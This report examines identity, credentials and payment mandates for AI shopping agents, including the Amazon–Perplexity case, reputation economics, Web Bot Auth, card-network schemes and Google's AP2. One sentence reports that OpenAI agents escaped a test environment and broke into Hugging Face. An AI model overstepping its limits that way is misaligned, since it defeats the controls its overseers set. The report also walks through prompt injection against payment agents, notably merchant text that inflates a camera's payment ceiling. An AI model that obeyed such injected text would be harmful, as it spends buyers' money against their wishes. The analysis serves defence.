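Amazon relied on computer hacking laws and won at first. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the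 agent. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary ban. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reports that the lawsuit was continuing in August.

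The ruling reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is a preliminary one under hacking laws, and it does not decide every other claim a shop might bring. Rijo therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar AI shopping agents. The ruling concerns who "accessed" a server and does not establish that an agent may disguise itself. A shop could still use its terms of use to require agents to identify themselves, and block those it detects. The court's reasoning also offers little help to a shop facing a Sybil attack. If the user is the real visitor, 200 agents with one owner count as one visitor, but the shop cannot see that unless the agents disclose whom they act for.

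### When it pays to cheat and start again

Online marketplaces have long used ratings to help strangers trust each other. A seller with a good rating has a reason to be honest, because cheating could damage that rating. But a seller that can abandon a bad rating and return under a new name may have very little to lose. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out when cheating and starting again is more profitable.

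In their model, trading happens in rounds. An agent can serve its customers honestly, or take their money once and restart with almost no reputation. The main variables are:

- *F*, the agent's average rating, and *M*, the depth of the record behind it, both between 0 and 1. A perfect score from three customers means a high *F* and a low *M*.
- *v*, the value of the orders that customers entrust to the agent each round. It rises with both *F* and *M*. A newcomer gets only a small amount, *v*₀.
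- *θ*, the share of those orders that a cheat can keep.
- *f*, the fee that an honest agent earns on each pound of orders.
- *k*, the cost of starting again.
- *β*, the value today of a pound earned in the next round.

The general solution needs a computer, but there is a simple version for reputations that change very slowly. If there is no deposit and the agent behaves honestly after its restart, cheating pays when:

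*θv* − *k* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*) > *fv*/(1 − *β*)

The left side is the stolen money, minus the cost of restarting, plus the value of all the fees the new identity will earn. The right side is the value of continuing honestly forever.

In one simulation, Gatta and colleagues let a cheat keep 70% of its orders, while an honest agent earns a 6% fee. A pound in the next round is worth 90p today. Suppose a perfect reputation brings in £10,000 of orders a round. Restarting then costs £500, and a newcomer gets £100 of orders a round. An agent with £5,000 of orders a round could steal £3,500, pay £500 to restart and then earn £6 a round, which is worth £54 today, for a total of £3,054. Honest trading would earn £300 a round, which is worth £3,000 today, so cheating is slightly more profitable.

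| Orders per round | Cheat and restart | Stay honest | Cheat, with a 10% deposit | Stay honest, with a 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £954 | £1,200 | £751 | £1,140 |
| £5,000 | £3,054 | £3,000 | £2,551 | £2,850 |
| £10,000 | £6,554 | £6,000 | £5,551 | £5,700 |

Without a deposit, cheating pays above about £4,460 of orders a round, because each extra pound of orders adds 70p to what a cheat can steal but only 60p to the value of honest trading. In this example, the agents with the best reputations are therefore the ones with a reason to cheat, which is the opposite of what ratings are for. The result is sensitive to how much future income is worth today. If a pound in the next round were worth 95p today, each pound of orders would add £1.20 to the value of honesty and cheating would never pay. In the original example, cheating would pay at every level of orders if restarting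 were free.

The simple version leaves out the cost of providing good service and the chance to rebuild a reputation after cheating, both of which would make cheating more attractive. It also leaves out the growth of an honest seller's business, which would make cheating less attractive. More seriously, a seller who cheats in the model always loses reputation. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent did worse without noticing, and a customer who notices nothing has no reason to leave a bad rating.

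### Deposits, entry fees and newcomers

The obvious remedy is to make restarting more expensive. In the example, a cost of about £1,054 instead of £500 would remove the temptation even for an agent with a perfect reputation. But if identities are cheap, nobody can tell a returning cheat from a first-time seller, so both have to pay. A newcomer earning £6 a round would need 176 rounds to earn the money back, unless its business grew. A large catering supplier would hardly notice the fee, but it might keep out somebody who repairs and resells grinders from a garage. Similarly, if the registration costs that Arbel and colleagues rely on are high enough to deter a cheat, they may also deter a small honest firm.

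A deposit that the market seizes from cheats is easier on newcomers if it rises with the value of their orders. At 10%, an agent locks up £10 for £100 of orders and £1,000 for £10,000. The table assumes that locking up money costs the seller 3% of the deposit each round. On those figures, honesty earns more than cheating at every level, and a deposit of about 8% would be just enough to ensure this.

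In practice, the cost of a deposit would differ from seller to seller. A firm with spare cash can lock it up cheaply, while a growing firm that needs the money for stock may have to borrow or turn orders away. Gatta and colleagues also prove that, in their model, larger deposits never lead honest agents to spend more on quality and can lead them to spend less, because each extra order earns less. Paying interest on deposits would reduce both problems. Somebody also has to decide that a seller cheated before seizing the money, and a dishonest customer could exploit that with false complaints.

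Another option is to erase the whole reputation of any agent that cheats. An agent that keeps its name after cheating may get a worse score but still attract customers with its long record. In the simulations, forcing agents that cheated to restart from nothing generally left fewer situations in which cheating was profitable.

Sybil attacks undermine all of these remedies, and Gatta and colleagues leave them out of the model. Suppose fake customers give a new identity enough of a reputation to attract £2,000 of orders straight away. It could steal £1,400, pay £500 to restart and do the same in the next round. It would make £900 a round before the cost of the fake customers, while an honest agent with a perfect reputation earns £600. Even with the 10% deposit, the cheat would make £700 a round.

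Gatta and colleagues build on "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", a 2001 paper in which Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick suggested giving each person a single identity that they could not replace. Because the identity would be free, it would not shut out sellers who are short of money. But somebody would have to check that nobody got two, and a seller without the right documents might fail the check.

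## Credentials that show who stands behind an agent

A register that gave every seller one permanent identity would help the café only if the supplier's agent could prove, during the sale, that the identity was its own. The usual proof is a credential, a signed digital statement about an agent that others can check. People speak loosely of "verified" agents, but a credential might support any of five quite different claims:

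1. This key signed the message. Whoever holds a particular secret code sent the offer of a £900 grinder, and nobody has altered it since.
2. This provider runs the agent. The offer came from the software company that the supplier uses, not from a program imitating it.
3. This principal stands behind it. The catering supplier itself will answer for the offer.
4. This code is running. The agent is the same version that somebody tested.
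5. This agent behaves well. It describes grinders truthfully and the boxes arrive.

The café's owner cares most about who will answer for the offer and whether the agent is honest, and those are the hardest claims to prove. One claim can also stay true while another becomes false, for example if the supplier rewrites its agent's instructions overnight without changing the model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, separates the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated, and warns that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

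Nearly every design starts with a digital signature, which depends on two matching codes called keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key and the text of an offer to compute a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the text. If somebody changes the price in the offer from £900 to £1,900, the check fails. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature without the private key. But the check doesn't show whose key it is, and the designs differ mainly in how they supply that information.

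### Signed web requests and card tokens

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name their software gives and the internet address they come from. Anyone can copy the name, and cloud companies rent the same internet addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is turning into a standard, uses a signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the group's September draft, describe the steps:

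1. The company that operates the agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent adds that address to each request, with the time of signing, an expiry time and a signature.
3. The website fetches the list of keys from the address, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request refers to.
4. The website checks the signature and decides how to treat the visitor.

A successful check proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another, so the protocol does not stop cheats from starting again under a new name. The protocol is for honest agents that want a website to recognise them when they return.

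The third step is easy to get wrong. If a website stores keys without recording which address each one came from, a thief's agent could sign with its own key and give the supplier's address, and the website would accept the signature as the supplier's. The supplier could not detect this, because the website would never contact the supplier's address.

The minimum version of the signature covers the name of the website but not the contents of the order. Someone who copied the café's signed request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop until the signature expired, and the draft recommends an expiry time of up to 24 hours. Agents can prevent this by also signing a fingerprint of the order (a short code that changes if the order does), but the draft does not require it.

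Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds an approval step. According to VentureBeat, merchants check an agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Web infrastructure companies can do this for them. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe how their employer, Cloudflare, does it. Cloudflare looks up the agent's key in Visa's directory, confirms that the request is current, and checks that a one-time number in the request has not appeared before, which stops a thief from resending a copied order. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, Cloudflare verifies the signature.

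The agent can also send data that links it to a customer's existing account. This could help the supplier if a thief's agent orders three grinders in the café's name, because the thief would need the café's account data as well as an approved agent. A valid signature shows that Visa approved the agent at some point and has not removed it since. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* goes further, telling merchants that checking the signature ensures that a request comes from a "trustworthy source".

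Mastercard Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature and a similar directory. It also ties a stand-in card number to a particular agent, so the cardholder can cut off that agent without replacing the card. Mastercard tells merchants to check that the signature on the payment data is valid, that the data belongs to the current exchange, and that the card credential matches its recorded fingerprint. The customer's bank knows who the cardholder is, so these checks provide fairly good evidence of who is behind a purchase.

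Visa and Mastercard designed these schemes so that shops could recognise buyers' agents, but the café needs to know who is behind an agent that is selling.

### Passing on a principal's authority

A delegated access token is a digital pass that lets software use part of someone's account. For example, a café owner can log in to a wholesaler's website and give a purchasing agent a token that allows it to place orders but not to change the delivery address. The owner doesn't have to share a password with the agent, and the token expires. Most websites that offer this use a standard called OAuth 2.0.

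Tobin South and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents in a 2025 paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and sets limits. The wholesaler can then record that the café's agent placed an order on the café's authority, instead of recording only that "the café" did. (Proof of exactly what the owner allowed requires a signed mandate.)

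Delegation becomes harder when agents pass their authority on to other agents. Suppose an owner lets a shopping agent spend £1,000, and it authorises a payment agent to spend £900 of that. The payment agent must not be able to pass on authority to spend more than £900, and whoever receives the order must be able to check every step back to the owner. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to check a longer chain, and that no deployed standard provides one.

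Many businesses have not yet given their agents identities of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations had done so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared access codes. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, criticises both shared codes and passwords that people hand to their agents, because the records then can't show who did what. It also warns about ordinary "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces that risk by tying a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

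Tokens suit a business that already has an account with the other side, but a verifiable credential is more useful between strangers. A trusted body, such as a bank or a company register, signs a statement that whoever holds a certain key acts for the catering supplier. The supplier's agent presents the statement and proves that it holds the key. The café's agent checks the issuer's signature and looks in a registry to see whether the issuer has withdrawn the statement.

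*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) combines such credentials with decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a public key without asking a central authority. Such an identifier proves only that its holder controls a key, so the other useful information has to come from the credentials' issuers. Ramil and colleagues warn that an attacker who took over an issuer could certify an agent whose model had been secretly replaced, and no check would fail. Even with the model fingerprint and monitoring they propose, the café would still have to trust some issuer to learn the name of the company behind a key.

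### Showing which program is running

Hardware attestation can prove which code a machine is running. A chip in the machine contains a private key from its manufacturer. When the agent's program starts, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of it. The café's agent can then check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compare the fingerprint with that of an audited version.

Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to the signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity whenever the agent does something critical. If a supplier replaced its agent's model after quoting a price, the check at payment would fail.

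A related system, SPIFFE, already issues short-lived identities to running programs after checking where and how they run. Otsuka and colleagues consider it the most mature option for authentication, but point out that it "authenticates the container and not the content", so an agent on a genuine server can still lie.

Attestation also leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The supplier's agent probably sends its text to a model on the developer's servers, so a fingerprint of the supplier's own machine does not cover the model. A manager's instruction to overstate the wattage may be in a settings file that nobody fingerprinted. In 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that anyone with physical access to a server, including a suspect who owns it, could extract attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000.

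### Registries, voluntary and compulsory

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent a number linked to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Separate registries collect customers' feedback and the results of outside checks. Anyone can register without permission, so a fraudster could register an agent under the supplier's name. The blockchain makes old entries hard to alter but does not ensure that they are true. An owner can also transfer an agent's number to someone else, so an honest seller could sell a well-reviewed identity to a fraudster.

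Compulsory registration would start from the legally responsible person instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls its proposal for this the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. Each AI system would be a registered legal object attached to one or more identified people or companies. It would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would test each act against those terms and the law in force at the time. Existing legal persons would answer for an AULA agent, whereas an A-corp, the proposed company run by AI, would itself be a legal person.

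Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. This fairly describes the signature schemes. Their remedy is much more ambitious than a list of names because it depends on software correctly applying legislation and court decisions during a sale. They list empirical validation as an open question.

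The table compares the designs, along with the registration scheme in the AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Design | What it can support | Who issues it | How it ends | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Key; provider, if the other side already knows whose web address it is | The agent's operator | The operator removes the key, and websites reject it once their copies expire | Yes, though still a draft |
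| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Key and provider; principal, if the agent sends account data | Visa | Visa removes the key from its directory | Launched in October 2025 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Key, provider and cardholder | Mastercard, with the customer's bank | Cancellation of the token or removal of the key | Launched in 2025 |
| Delegated access token | Principal's account; key, if the token is tied to one | The service that holds the account | Expiry or cancellation | Widely for ordinary software, less so for agents |
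| Verifiable credential | Whatever the issuer states, such as the principal | Any body that the other side trusts | The issuer marks it as withdrawn | For people; mostly proposals for agents |
| Hardware attestation | Code | The chip maker or cloud company | The other side stops accepting the chip's key or the code's fingerprint | Yes, in cloud computing |
| ERC-8004 | Key; some evidence of behaviour from feedback | Agents' owners register themselves | The owner changes or abandons the entry | Yes, on Ethereum |
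| AULA | Principal | An independent legal registry | Withdrawal of the agent's authority | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Provider | The Federal Trade Commission | Deregistration | No |

None of these designs proves that an agent behaves well. Feedback and audits can provide evidence, but only about what the agent did before.

### The fake supplier tries two of them

Suppose a fraudster sets up a web address that differs from the real supplier's by one hyphen, publishes a key there and offers the café a grinder for £900 in a request signed under Web Bot Auth. The café's agent fetches the key and checks the signature, which is valid because the fraudster controls that address. If the café has never bought from the supplier, the fraud succeeds.

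Impersonating a coffee bean supplier can fail if a café has bought from that supplier before and its agent saved the address. Ordinary code would then detect that the new offer came from a different address, however convincing the text was. The copycat Russell & Bromley sites could have signed their messages too, so checking the signatures would have helped only someone who already knew the retailer's real address.

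Suppose instead that AULA is in force and the café's agent deals only with registered agents. It rejects an unregistered impostor. It also rejects one that claims the real supplier's entry, because the impostor cannot sign with the supplier's key. The fraudster's best option is probably to form a company with a similar name and truthfully register an agent as belonging to that company. If the café's agent accepts any registered seller, it will pay the £900 to the fraudster.

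This time, though, the café can find out which company took its money. That helps if the company has assets or a traceable owner. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identities, which makes it harder to invent a director, but a fraudster can still pay a real person to lend a name. Blycha and colleagues also list participants outside the framework among its limits, and a foreign seller that never registered would be such a participant. To get the protection, the café would have to give up that seller's lower prices.

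### Standards bodies and the AI AGENT Act

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask for views on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, Booth (2026) addressed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), summarizes the responses and invites further comments, so businesses do not yet have a finished guide.

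The project may not help the café much anyway. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes it as a demonstration for enterprise settings, where one organisation can decide which agents to admit and issue their credentials. In *Back to the Future*, NIST accepts that consumer agents are a harder case, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring ways to give agents authenticators tied to their users' identities. In August, NIST described that work as "still in early phases".

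EMVCo, which the main card networks own, maintains the technical standards for chip cards. Visa promised at launch to align its protocol with the work of EMVCo, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation. A shared standard would be useful because Visa and Mastercard started with separate directories, and shops would prefer not to handle a different scheme for every network.

The AI AGENT Act would give registration legal force in the United States. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Warner cited the incident, according to a law firm's analysis of the bill (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But a register would have done little to stop those agents, because an agent breaking into a system has no reason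 to present a credential.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, is mainly about access. It would let people appoint agents to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and those platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. Agents would have to act with ordinary care, follow their users' directions, keep records of their actions and not pass on their authority without specific permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could remove a provider that broke these duties.

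CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* makes the register sound stricter than the draft bill does. The FTC could let providers register on their own word, and it or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them, so a dishonest provider might have months of access before anyone checked it closely. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could earn all its revenue from the industry, but not most of it from a single provider or platform.

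The draft would also require NIST to find or write standards within 180 days for limited and revocable delegation, checking an agent's identity and registration, communicating revocation in real time, and keeping auditable records. That deadline looks optimistic because Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity.

Like the card networks' schemes, the bill deals with agents that act for users, so it would not cover a catering supplier's sales agent that negotiates directly with a café. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user, or who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something unauthorised.

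### Privacy, gatekeepers and stolen keys

Credentials can reveal too much. If the café's agent showed the same credential to five suppliers, they could compare their records, work out that the café urgently needed a grinder and keep their prices high. Sharing information this way could do more harm to a person buying medicine.

Meunier and Major suggest using keys that represent a company or role instead of an individual, and changing them regularly. They add that anyone who does not want their agent identified should not use their protocol. A Web Bot Auth key may belong to a provider with thousands of customers, including the café. This protects the café's privacy, but it also prevents the supplier from telling who is behind the order.

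*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* lists zero-knowledge proofs as a possible solution. These prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The café's agent could prove that it acts for some registered British company without naming the company. If the café then refused to pay, somebody would still need to be able to name it. A registry could keep the name and release it only under a court order, but it would be an attractive target for hackers.

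Relying on gatekeepers could let Visa and Mastercard decide whose agents may shop. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a shop block most automated traffic but admit every agent registered with either network. A small developer that neither network approved might lose access to many shops at once, without any of them considering its agent.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* responds that its protocol is open and works with existing web infrastructure, while most alternatives would require millions of merchants to do custom engineering for each AI company, which is impractical. This is a good argument for a common format, but it does not answer the complaint, because Visa still decides who joins the registry even though anyone may read the rules.

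Under the AI AGENT Act draft, a large platform that rejected an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to explain why, give the provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and report the refusal to the FTC, which could overrule it. Tech Policy Press describes truly independent agents as a possible counterweight to dominant platforms. But the bill would also make the FTC a gatekeeper. Its definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for their own use, so hobbyists would have to register, as OpenAI would.

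Stolen keys are a more practical worry, and the Web Bot Auth draft has no way to revoke them. The operator can remove a stolen key from its published list, but other parties keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies, and the sample list in the draft has a lifetime of a day. If a thief copied the supplier's key at 9:00 and the supplier removed it from the list at 9:05, some customers' agents could still accept forged offers until the next morning. Short expiry times limit the reuse of old signatures, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

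Refreshing more often would shorten that period but would add traffic and cause more failures when a directory goes offline. Keeping the key inside a security chip makes it hard to copy. An intruder who controls the agent may still be able to make the chip sign messages, but only until the owner shuts them out.

### Verified and still dishonest

A credential can make some frauds more convincing. Suppose the café's agent follows hidden text in an invoice and pays a thief's account. The agent has its own key, its provider is on every register and its code has not changed, so all the checks succeed. The records then show a properly authenticated agent making a payment. The Bankrbot attacker relied on something similar, because the payment order did come from Grok's account.

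The Coalition for Secure AI wants checks before every critical operation. These would catch altered code but not an injected instruction, which leaves the code unchanged. Monitoring might catch an agent that suddenly started paying strangers, but it would be less likely to catch a sales agent that had always exaggerated.

Credentials, like passports, are meant to identify their holders, not to prove that they are honest. With a credential, a victim knows whom to complain about, and others can refuse to deal with that agent or its owner again. That deters a provider with a valuable business much more than it deters somebody who can register a new company next week. It also works slowly. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, a platform could exclude a registered agent for fraud only if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", so at least two customers would have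 to lose money first.

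## Signed payment mandates and what they fail to prove

The supplier can use a credential to check whose agent is placing an order, but it also needs to know that the café's owner agreed to spend £900 on a grinder. The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are meant to show this. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while the buyer is away.

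Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance at the same time. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using it, along with a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent, as a starting point for shared standards. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is also developing a way for the businesses involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

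### Two mandates for one order

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Job | In the café's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the order and makes the purchase | The café's purchasing agent |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the order and supplies the goods | The supplier, perhaps through its sales agent |
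| Credential provider | Holds the buyer's means of payment and releases it for a particular order | The café's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | The supplier's card processor |
| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer what they are approving and obtains their consent | An approval screen on the owner's phone |

One company can fill several of these roles, and any of them except the trusted surface may use a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on ordinary code to limit the damage.

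The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping protocol, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

Each mandate has a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase, and an open form, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent will make later.

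A hash, or fingerprint, of the order links the two closed mandates. The supplier first signs the final order, for one grinder at £900, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed order. A thief who attached the café's payment mandate to a different order would fail the check, because the hash of that order would not match. The link also protects privacy, because the credential provider can match the payment to the order without seeing what the café bought. The two records can still be put together in a dispute.

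### Buying the grinder with the owner present

If the owner is available to approve the purchase, it works like this:

1. The owner asks for a grinder, and the agent agrees an order with the supplier.
2. The supplier signs the order and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses one of the café's cards, drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The owner sees the grinder and the price on the approval screen and confirms with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then has both mandates signed.
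5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, which checks that the order is the one it signed.
7. The supplier's processor checks the payment mandate and the hash, then takes the payment. The supplier and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

The signature in step 4 may not be the owner's. Under AP2, the owner can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after the owner approves. In the second case, the signature shows only that the provider vouches for the owner's approval, which is weak evidence if the café is in a dispute with the provider.

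When the owner is present, AP2 may not add much. The specification itself notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process.

### Buying it while the owner is away

The other mode matters more for an agent that buys without supervision. Before leaving, the owner approves two open mandates on the trusted surface. The open checkout mandate might list three acceptable grinders by product code and two suppliers. The open payment mandate might set a maximum of £1,000 and allow payment only to those suppliers and only with the café's business card. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows, and its example mandates last an hour.

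The agent then finds a grinder for £900, and the supplier signs the order. This time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The supplier checks the grinder against the list of acceptable items. The credential provider checks that £900 is within the limit and that the supplier is a permitted payee. Ordinary code must do these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. If the supplier isn't sure an order meets the conditions, it can require the owner to come back and confirm it.

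This would prevent one of the simplest losses. If the owner set a ceiling of £700 and the agent committed to £900, the credential provider would refuse to release the payment. The supplier does not need to see the ceiling while the agents haggle. However, a supplier that runs its own payment processor would see it once the café tried to pay, and could quote closer to it next time.

An agent could use one open mandate to approve two orders, so that the café buys two grinders. AP2 forbids this but relies mostly on the shopping agent's code to prevent it. Credential providers and processors may reject the second order, but the security rules do not require them to. The documentation also defines a payment's maximum in whole pence or cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. A developer who copied that example could set a limit that is wrong by a factor of 100.

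AP2 doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so it leaves the problem of long delegation chains unsolved.

### What a valid signature leaves out

If every check succeeds, the records show that someone with the right key approved certain conditions, that the supplier offered this grinder at £900 and that the order met the conditions. They also show that nobody has altered the mandates since. This evidence helps a supplier whose customer denies placing an order, but contract law determines whether the order binds the café.

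The records may be less useful to a café that was lied to. If the signed order includes the false figure of 650 watts, the café has the supplier's signature on that figure. But AP2 leaves the contents of the order to other standards, and the order in AP2's example contains little more than a product name, a price, and the delivery and returns terms. AP2 also does not require anyone to sign an earlier message in which the sales agent gave the wattage.

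The owner also couldn't use AP2's standard conditions to require a motor of at least 500 watts. Developers can define new conditions, but a supplier's software must reject any mandate with a condition it doesn't recognise.

More generally, the agent drafts the mandate after reading product pages, messages and the results of software tools, and AP2's mandates leave all of that unsigned. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the ways an attacker could exploit this and other gaps in version 0.2. They found 48 threats, eight of which they rated high:

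| What the attacker corrupts | Threats | Rated high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the mandate | 10 | 2 | A merchant's terms lead the agent to request too high a ceiling |
| Proof of who acted | 9 | 1 | A competitor's software uses tools reserved for the credential provider |
| Software and directories | 13 | 3 | A look-alike web address moves the agent to an older, less secure version of AP2 |
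| The state of the transaction | 9 | 1 | A fraudster's agent falsely reports that a cardholder passed an extra check |
| Records of who is responsible | 7 | 1 | A shared payment service gives one shop a token that belongs to another shop's customer |

Each threat's rating is the average of two scores from 0 to 10, multiplied by 0.97. The first is a conventional security score, and the second measures how much the agent's own features, such as its independence and use of tools, make the attack worse. The multiplier lowers the rating slightly because the attacks had been demonstrated but not yet seen in real use. Misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate scored 8.3 and 6.5, which gives 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0 for a high rating. The ratings are for agents with no defences in place. One person assigned them, but eight outside experts who scored a sample of the threats chose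 the same band in 111 of 120 ratings.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-rated threats. This is good evidence that the attacks work against a system with the weaknesses the paper describes, but it doesn't show how many businesses will build such systems. The tests also left out the card networks and banks, which might stop some of the payments.

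### The $50 camera that cost $80

In one demonstration, a buyer asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves a shopping agent to buy it. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares each draft mandate with the buyer's request. That agent originally had to raise an alarm if the amount was too high or a restriction was missing.

The developer then releases a new prompt that lets this checking agent accept differences the circumstances seem to justify. A dishonest merchant exploits this. The merchant claims in its product terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.

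The shopping agent copies these terms into the open payment mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation as reasonable. The approval screen gives the camera's expected price as $50 and presents the extra $30 as headroom, so the buyer approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The shopping agent signs the closed mandates, and every later check passes because $80 is within the limit the buyer approved.

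Under the proposed solution, the developer would keep a record of every change to the agents' prompts, and a fixed rule outside the model would decide when to raise the alarm. A merchant could state a price, but nothing in its text could justify raising a ceiling or removing a restriction. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, warn the buyer if the mandate did not restrict the payee, and reject any maximum above the buyer's own limit.

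The last step requires the trusted surface to get that limit independently of the agent. It cannot use a language model, so it can't reliably work out the limit from a conversation. The café's owner would probably have to type "£700" into a form, which is little extra work for a much stronger safeguard. In a system without that rule, a buyer who approves an $80 ceiling without reading it would still be at risk.

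In another attack, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. The agent sends the processor a low risk score and a false report that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the processor skips the check. AP2's documentation describes these risk signals as coming from the trusted surface, but in Google's reference code the shopping agent can fill them in. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting the signals only when an authorised source has signed them.

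They also built a scanner to help developers find such weaknesses. It detected all six threats they tested for in one design, but only three of five in a design with several smaller agents, where it missed the misleading merchant text every time.

### When a wallet signs away too much

AP2 purchases can also use stablecoins through the x402 protocol. The café's wallet must then sign a separate message authorising the transfer on the blockchain. With a card, the issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. With a stablecoin, the coin's program on the blockchain checks only the details in the wallet's message and never receives the mandate.

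Researchers at the University of Notre Dame published two papers on this mismatch in November 2026. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who lets an agent pay a coffee company up to $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit" that names the company, the amount and Friday's date, so everything on the screen matches what the buyer approved. But the permit only gives the company a right to withdraw $25, and Friday is the deadline for registering that right, not for using it. Somebody who stole the company's key a month later could still use the right to send the $25 to any address.

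Under the paper's test, a signed message is safe only if the mandate allows every sequence of transfers that somebody holding the message could cause. The permit fails because somebody holding it could transfer money to a stranger next month. To pass, a message has to fix who receives the money, cap the total and limit when the money can move.

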